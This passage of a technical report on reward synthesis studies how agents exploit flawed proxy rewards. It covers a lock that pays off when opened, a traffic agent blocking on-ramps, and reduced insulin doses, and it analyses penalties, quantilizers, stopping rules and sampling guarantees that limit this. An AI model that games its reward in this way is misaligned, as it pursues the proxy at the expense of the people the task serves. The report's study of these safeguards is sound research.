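The KL penalty works badly because it grows only with the logarithm of rarity. Always opening the lock produces a divergence of ln(2²¹), or 14.6. At λ = 5 the penalty is 73, less than the prize of 81.8. At λ = 10 the agent mostly leaves the lock shut, but it exits hardly more often than the base policy. The χ² divergence grows in proportion to rarity, so the penalty for always opening the lock is about 82.6, slightly more than the prize.

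The last two rows differ only in r, the correlation between the two rewards. Its true value is about 0.99996 because the base policy almost never opens the lock. A designer who estimated r from a few thousand runs would almost certainly see perfect agreement, set r = 1, and remove the penalty. The penalty's protection therefore depends on knowing how wrong the reward is in states the sample didn't reach.

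#### What each guarantee assumes

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their penalised objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy. The theorem requires that the correlation r is positive under the base policy and that the agent visits only state-action pairs the base policy also visits. They also prove that almost no penalty on action choices alone can give such a bound. In a long task, slightly different actions can lead to very different states. In one of their simulations, a policy that gives diabetic patients slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, while the patients' glucose drifts far out of the healthy range.

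In one of their experiments, a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, which is correlated with short commutes under ordinary driving. The agent that maximised it without restraint blocked the highway on-ramps, so cars already on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Agent | Traffic, thousands | Pandemic policy | Glucose control, thousands |
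|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy maximised without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on state-action visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

The penalised rows use whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward. A designer who can't observe the true reward can't choose the strength this way, so these results show what a well-tuned penalty can achieve rather than what a designer should expect.

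*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of a KL penalty depends largely on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent of true usefulness and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, the agent becomes more useful without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that usefulness is itself light-tailed and unbounded. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy and are no more useful than it is. Bounded weights and features rule out infinite rewards, but the errors can still depend on usefulness, as in the lock, where the entire error falls on one unacceptable policy.

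Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring text under Starling 7B, an open reward model. If a policy gave 1% of its responses as the highest-scoring text they found, this would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.026, so a KL penalty would easily outweigh the gain. Opening the lock 1% of the time adds about 0.09 units and raises the average return by about 0.8. A KL penalty can therefore work well for one reward and fail for another, depending on how large the possible gain is compared with how rarely the base policy finds it.

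Quantilizers need a base policy that performs adequately on whatever the reward leaves out, and a limit on how far the reward can underestimate a policy. Carey shows that without that limit, pure imitation has the best guarantee. In experiments with human demonstrations on three simulated tasks, quantilizers beat agents that maximised the flawed reward. They did clearly better than imitation only in a hopping task with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task the theory covered. The quantilizers in these experiments only approximated the one in the theorem, because they had to learn the top-ranked behaviour from a limited set of recordings.

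#### Stopping early and assuming the worst

An agent can also stop optimising an imperfect reward before its true performance falls. Karwowski and colleagues train agents on such rewards in small random environments and find that true performance rises and then falls in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. They derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. The rule stops training when the gain in computed reward per unit of change in the occupancy measure drops below a threshold.

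The threshold depends on an upper limit on the angle between the computed reward and the true one, after removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies. This angle can't be determined from a violation level, because a reward can satisfy nearly every comparison and still point in a very different direction. If the designer sets the limit too low, the rule may give no protection. Stopping early also reduced the reward in the experiments, by an average of 10% to 44% depending on the environment.

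A designer who has kept the sampled constraints can give the agent every reward that fits the sample, rather than just one, and have it maximise the worst case. In the lock, the best-margin rewards have w₁ = 1 and any w₂ between −1 and 1. Exiting is worth 1 under all of them, while opening the lock is worth anything from 0 to 163.6, so the agent exits.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) develop a version of this idea for rewards that have a given correlation with a proxy, including a variant for rewards linear in known features. In five simulated environments, their agents had better worst-case returns than agents with the χ² penalty. The correlation does not constrain the reward for state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues therefore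 prove their guarantee only for agents that avoid such pairs.

For reward synthesis, the worst-case approach gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how rare the missing constraints are. The argument here is this report's own and assumes the strict reading. If the task is realisable, the full program's reward satisfies every sampled constraint, though perhaps by a smaller margin than the solver reported, so the designer must also keep rewards with smaller positive margins in the set. Suppose the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case lead over a known acceptable policy. The acceptable policy has a lead of zero over itself, so the agent's choice has a lead of at least zero under every reward in the set. The set includes the full program's reward, under which every unacceptable policy has a negative lead, so a deterministic choice must be acceptable.

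The agent needs the feature expectations of an acceptable policy to do this. The designer could just run that policy in the environment where she computed those expectations.

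## What holds when the constraints met in use are not drawn like the sampled ones?

A violation probability always refers to the sampling distribution P, but the comparisons that decide whether a reward works may follow another distribution, Q. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) calls P the nominal distribution and Q the deployment distribution, and lists reasons why they differ: operating conditions may have changed, the decision may depend on rare stressful cases, or the behaviour of interacting agents may itself produce Q. The last is the hardest to handle in reward synthesis, because the agent learns from the reward that the sample helped to choose, so Q can change with the sample instead of staying fixed.

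### A fixed change of distribution

Let B be the set of comparisons that the reward violates, so that P(B) ≤ ε. If Q never gives a set of comparisons more than C times its probability under P, then

Q(B) ≤ C · ε

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set. It leads to a second bound:

Q(B) ≤ ε + TV(P, Q)

Suppose icy roads appear in 5% of a simulator's driving comparisons and 20% of those met in use, with no other difference. Then C is 4 and the total variation distance is 15%. At ε = 1%, the first bound gives 4% and the second 16%. To bring the first bound back to 1%, the designer can sample at ε = 0.25%, which takes about four times as many comparisons. The second bound is better when Q includes comparisons that P never produces. If these make up 1% of the comparisons in use and the rest follow P, no finite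 C exists, but the second bound is 2%.

A designer who can't tell which of ten distributions will apply can draw each constraint from one of the ten, chosen at random with equal probability. C is then at most 10 for all ten.

Both bounds assume the worst case, in which the extra probability falls on violated comparisons. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of classifiers for tabular data, illustrates why it matters where the probability falls, using two shifts of equal total variation distance. One lowers the classifier's accuracy by moving probability into the region where it makes mistakes, while the other raises accuracy.

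The bounds also require the designer to know something about Q. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives a total variation bound for prediction sets, but notes that no guarantee holds for an arbitrary Q and that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without the densities of P and Q. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) makes a similar point about sampled constraints and uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn P into Q.

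In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026), such a shift adds a term to the sampled guarantee. The term depends on the ratio of the shift to the size of the perturbations that the solution already withstands. A reward program has a similar buffer in its margin, which gives the following derived bound. Measure the distance between two Δ vectors by adding up the absolute differences of their entries. No weight exceeds 1, so two leads differ by at most this distance. Now pair the comparisons from Q with comparisons from P so that the average distance is W. A reversed comparison from Q must be paired either with a violated one from P or with one more than η away, and the second case has probability at most W/η. Therefore

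probability of a reversed comparison under Q ≤ ε + W/η

With the six-cell grid's margin of 0.185, an average shift of 0.001 adds about half a percentage point.

### When search picks the comparison

An agent that maximises reward may settle on a single unacceptable policy. Q then puts all its probability on the comparison with that policy. If this comparison has probability p under P, then C = 1/p and the total variation distance is 1 − p. The two bounds become ε/p and 1 + ε − p, and both reach 1 when p falls to ε. In the lock with twenty digits, C is above a million.

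If p is larger than ε, the comparison can't be among the violated ones, because together they have probability at most ε. But when ε = 1%, at most 99 comparisons can have probability above ε. When P is continuous, each comparison has probability zero. P and Q are then mutually singular, meaning that each gives probability one to a set that the other gives probability zero. As *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains, two distributions are mutually singular exactly when their total variation distance equals 1.

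Restrained agents have stronger guarantees. For a quantilizer, the first bound applies with C = 1/q, which gives the limit of ε/q. For an agent with a KL penalty, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance from P to the square root of half the agent's KL divergence from P. The distance is therefore at most 10% when the divergence is 0.02, but the inequality gives no information when the divergence is 2 or more.

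### State-action constraints

When each constraint concerns one state-action pair, the effect of a violation depends on how often the agent visits that pair. This effect can be quantified in the inverse program of Kamoutsi and colleagues, where the expert is within q(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal for the inferred cost if all constraints hold with error q.

Their proof uses the state-action constraints only once, to add up the slack over the optimal policy's visits. Violations at pairs that this policy never visits make no difference. The bound below is a derivation that weakens these constraints accordingly. It assumes that

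- the expert's total discounted slack is at most e;
- the slack is at least −e outside a set B, with P(B) ≤ ε, and at least −M inside it;
- the optimal policy's occupancy measure, scaled to add up to one, gives no set more than C times its probability under P.

The optimal policy then makes at most a fraction Cε of its visits inside B, so its average slack per visit is at least −e − CMε. Its discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so its total slack is at least −(e + CMε)/(1 − γ). Since total slack is expected cost minus the average of u at the start, the optimal policy's cost is at most (e + CMε)/(1 − γ) below that average, while the expert's is at most e above it. Adding the two gives

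expert's cost − lowest possible cost ≤ e(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) + CMε/(1 − γ)

In the sampled program, e is the error q the solver returns and ε is the ordinary violation level. The first term is the original bound, and the second accounts for the constraints the sample missed.

The designer controls ε through the number of samples. M follows from the limits on the weights. If the known functions lie between −1 and 1 and the absolute weights add up to at most θ for each of c and u, M is at most θ(2 + γ), which is 29 when θ = 10 and γ = 0.9. C measures how badly P covers the places the optimal policy visits. Since the three numbers are multiplied, a C ten times larger requires about ten times as many samples to keep the product the same.

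With this bound, the number of samples does not grow with the state and action dimensions, as it does when the samples must cover every pair. In the earlier example with 13 variables, a tolerance of 0.1 added 1.1 to the expert's possible gap. Meeting that tolerance took 817,000 samples with one state dimension and one action dimension, and 40 billion with two of each. If C = 10 and M = 30, a violation level of 0.037% adds the same 1.1, and about 111,000 samples are enough in any dimension.

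C can be much larger than 10, and sometimes no finite C exists. This happens for a deterministic policy with continuous actions, because it takes a single action in each state, so its visits lie on a surface to which a uniform P gives probability zero. The argument works for any policy, not just the optimal one, so the designer can instead compare the expert with a slightly randomised policy. With finitely many actions, drawing the action uniformly contributes at most a factor of |A| to C. Even then, C is close to 49,152 for the agent that bumps into one wall forever on the 128-by-128 grid, and the bound is useless once Cε reaches 1.

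### The occupancy depends on the answer

The policy in this bound is optimal for the inferred cost, which depends on the sample, so the designer again can't choose P to match the policy's visits.

Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest sampling from the expert's occupancy measure. On its own, this would leave out every action the expert never takes, and those are the actions whose cost the program might set too low. The designer could instead draw the state from the expert's visits and the action uniformly. That covers the first departure from the expert's behaviour, but one departure can lead to states the expert never visits.

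After solving the linear program, the designer can compute the optimal policy and measure C. The inequality holds for whatever value she finds, with no change to β. But once she has the optimal policy, she can compare its cost with the expert's directly, so she no longer needs the inequality.

Noise in the environment allows a bound on C before sampling. Suppose neither the start distribution nor any transition gives a set of states more than K times its probability under P. Every policy's normalised state visits are a weighted average of the start distribution and transition distributions, so they obey the same limit. If actions are drawn uniformly, C is at most K · |A| for all policies. For example, if the state lies between 0 and 1 and each move lands uniformly in an interval of width 0.2, K is 5, and with four actions C is at most 20. With six such coordinates, K is 5⁶ and the bound on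 C is 62,500. This bound removes the circularity but brings back the exponential growth with dimension.

### Distributions that respond to the decision

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, build the circularity into the problem. Let Q(x) be the distribution of constraints that results from deploying decision x. They call x\* a performative solution if it is the best of all decisions y that satisfy

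probability that y violates a constraint drawn from Q(x\*) ≤ ε

Such a decision is a fixed point. Deploying it produces the distribution under which it is the best choice.

To find one, Zhu and Han deploy a decision, draw fresh constraints from the distribution it produces, solve the sampled program, deploy the answer and repeat. The usual binomial sum applies to each round, but it bounds violations under the previous decision's distribution. They assume that violation probabilities change by at most L per unit of distance between decisions, so the new decision's violation probability under its own distribution is at most ε plus L times the length of the last step. This bound approaches ε as the steps shrink.

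The steps shrink if the map from one decision to the next is a contraction, meaning it brings any two decisions closer together. Zhu and Han prove that the map is a contraction when the objective is strongly convex, the constraints can be satisfied with slack, and the distribution changes little enough when the decision changes.

The existence proof is one of two parts of the theory that need repair. It uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires the set of best responses to be convex. The proof doesn't establish convexity, and limits on violation probabilities often define non-convex sets. The problem disappears if each best response is unique, as the convergence theorem assumes.

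The other, more serious difficulty is that the convergence theorem assumes the sampled answer approaches the exact one as the sample grows. But the sampled program enforces every constraint it draws, so its answer approaches a decision that violates none of them. Suppose the task is to find the smallest number that is at least as large as 90% of uniform draws between 0 and 1. The exact answer is 0.9, but the sampled answer tends to 1. The theorem would have to be restated for the case where no constraint may be violated.

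In Zhu and Han's experiment, a designer trains a linear filter to separate harmful prompts to a language model from harmless ones. Attackers reword their prompts in response, and the designer retrains the filter on the results. The filter's weights quickly settled near a fixed point. This is weak evidence about real attackers, because the formula for their response, as printed, moves each prompt further onto its correct side of the filter's boundary, which makes harmful prompts easier to catch.

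In reward synthesis, the decision would be the weight vector w, and Q(w) would describe comparisons with the policies that an agent trained on w tends to choose. The designer could make the objective strongly convex by minimising the squared length of w while requiring every lead to be at least 1. The requirement that Q change smoothly with w is harder to meet, because an exact maximiser jumps from one policy to another when their values cross.

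In the six-cell grid, with reward x for white cells and y for the shaded one, the design process can cycle forever even though the objective is strongly convex. Suppose each round's only constraint is the comparison between the detour and the agent's latest policy. At x = 1 and y = −1, the agent bumps into the wall in a white cell forever. The comparison is then −5.905x ≥ η, and the solver returns x = −1, y = 0. The agent now goes to the shaded cell and bumps into the wall there forever. The new comparison is 3.095x − 9y ≥ η, and the solver returns the starting values, x = 1 and y = −1.

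An agent with a KL penalty responds smoothly to changes in the reward, and Zhu and Han use such agents as their main example. Suppose the agent chooses between two options, the penalty has strength λ, and raising one reward weight by 1 changes the difference between the options' returns by 80. The probability of each option then changes by at most 20/λ per unit of that weight. A large enough λ could make the rounds converge, but the agent would then barely respond to the reward.

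### Searching for violated constraints

Keeping the earlier comparisons breaks the cycle. The designer can then look for the most damaging comparison on purpose:

1. Solve the program with the comparisons collected so far.
2. Plan under the resulting reward to find the unacceptable policy with the highest value.
3. Stop if every acceptable policy beats it by at least η. Otherwise, add the failed comparison and return to step 1.

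Ng and Russell's method for an expert known only through trajectories was already a loop of this kind. Abbeel and Ng used one for apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Their loop ends when no reward gives the expert more than a small advantage over all the policies found so far. They show that this takes a small number of rounds and yields a policy that performs close to the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even if the loop never recovers that reward. They aim to match the expert's behaviour, whereas a reward-synthesis loop must end with a reward that keeps its margin.

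*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) frames the same task as maximum-margin prediction over a space of policies. Its subgradient method adjusts the weights in small steps and can use an existing fast planner. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006), the required margin depends on a loss, so the teacher's example must beat very different policies by a larger margin than similar ones. If the loss is a sum over the state-action pairs a policy visits, the planner can find the most violated constraint by adding the loss to the reward and planning as usual.

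In the six-cell grid, the designer can start with the two comparisons against routes through the shaded cell. The loop then runs as follows.

| Round | Reward | Solver's margin | Best route other than the detour | Detour's lead over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1, y = −1 | 1.458 | bump into the wall forever | −5.905 |
| 2 | x ≈ −0.110, y = −1 | 0.649 | detour with one bump | 0.065 |
| 3 | x ≈ −0.313, y = −1 | 0.185 | straight route, or detour with one bump | 0.185 |

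Two added comparisons are enough to solve the program for infinitely many routes.

Planning can also handle enormous acceptable sets that have a simple description. Suppose the acceptable policies on the 128-by-128 grid are those that turn left in the start cell. The looser reading then involves more than 10^19,727 comparisons, but the designer can find the worst one with four planning runs. One run fixes the left turn and minimises the return. The other three each fix a different action in that cell and maximise the return. The search may be much harder if the acceptable set has no such structure.

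If the planning is exact, every comparison is guaranteed to hold when the loop stops, and the guarantee doesn't involve ε, β or P. The reward is also optimal for the full program, because it satisfies all the constraints and already has the largest margin possible under a subset of them. Each round adds a new comparison, so the loop must end if there are finitely many policies, though it may take a very large number of rounds.

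Approximate planning gives this certificate only if the designer can bound its error. If the planner's answer is within κ of the best unacceptable policy, every comparison leads by at least η − κ. One way to get such a bound is to find a function u that satisfies

u(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γE[u(s′)] for every state s and action a

This is the approximate linear program's inequality reversed, and it makes u at least as large as every policy's value. For each of the three maximising runs, checking it involves at most 65,536 inequalities, one per state-action pair, and covers every policy the run allows. A trained agent provides no such bound, because it may fail to find a better policy only because it explored too little, as with a learner that never opens the lock.

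### Why searched comparisons don't count as draws

The proof of the average scenario bound relies on every comparison being equally likely to fail when left out. A comparison found by search breaks this symmetry, since it was added to the program only because an earlier reward violated it.

Suppose a reward has ten features, and an approximate planner explores only the left half of a map. The designer collects 5,000 failures from this planner and enters N = 5,000 in the binomial sum. The formula returns a violation level below 1% at β = one in a million, but the reward could violate every comparison that involves the right half. *Scen-Opt* (2026), which presents a web tool for solving scenario programs, accordingly describes the theory's guarantees as applying to independent, identically distributed data.

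A designer who wants a probabilistic claim after searching can start with a random sample large enough for de Farias and Van Roy's uniform theorem and keep all of it while adding searched comparisons. Otherwise, she needs a fresh sample. In the six-cell grid, at ε = 1% and β = 1 in 100,000, the uniform theorem requires 13,391 comparisons, while a fresh test requires 1,146 with no failures.

In *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016), each round draws a new design sample, solves the program and tests the solution on further random constraints. If the test fails, the method discards all of that round's constraints, including those that exposed the failure, so the rounds are independent. If each round has at least a 60% chance of producing a good solution, and the test is perfect, the chance of needing more than 23 rounds is below one in a billion.

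In an example with 11 variables, ε = 0.5% and β = 10⁻¹², a single program needs 10,440 constraints. Calafiore used 2,000, with 63,000 more for each test. Over 100 runs, the method took an average of 1.27 rounds and never more than four. It finished in 224 seconds on average, against 2,790 for the single large program, because checking a constraint takes much less computation than optimising with it. In reward synthesis, discarding failures would be wasteful if each one took a long search to find, but the designer can keep them as long as the final test uses new constraints.

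Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, prove a guarantee for this kind of separation. They generate k candidate solutions by any method that doesn't use the n validation scenarios. With probability at least 1 − β, every candidate then satisfies

true violation probability ≤ observed failure rate + √(ln(k/β) / (2n))

For 1,000 candidates, a million scenarios and β = 5%, the added term is 0.22%. The search uses 10,000 other scenarios, leaving the million for the final choice. On problems such as packing a knapsack with items of uncertain weight, the version that allows for the added term met the required reliability in every test with normally distributed uncertainty. Its average loss in the objective was at most 0.64%. The standard alternative puts the scenarios inside the optimisation and lets a fixed fraction of them fail. In a harder set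 of tests with other distributions, this alternative missed the required reliability in 65% of cases, even with 10,000 scenarios.

For rewards that pass with no failures, the earlier formula for a fresh test needs fewer comparisons. At ε = 1% and β = one in a million, testing one reward takes 1,375 comparisons and testing twenty takes 1,673, because the designer only has to divide β by twenty. She must choose all twenty before drawing the test.
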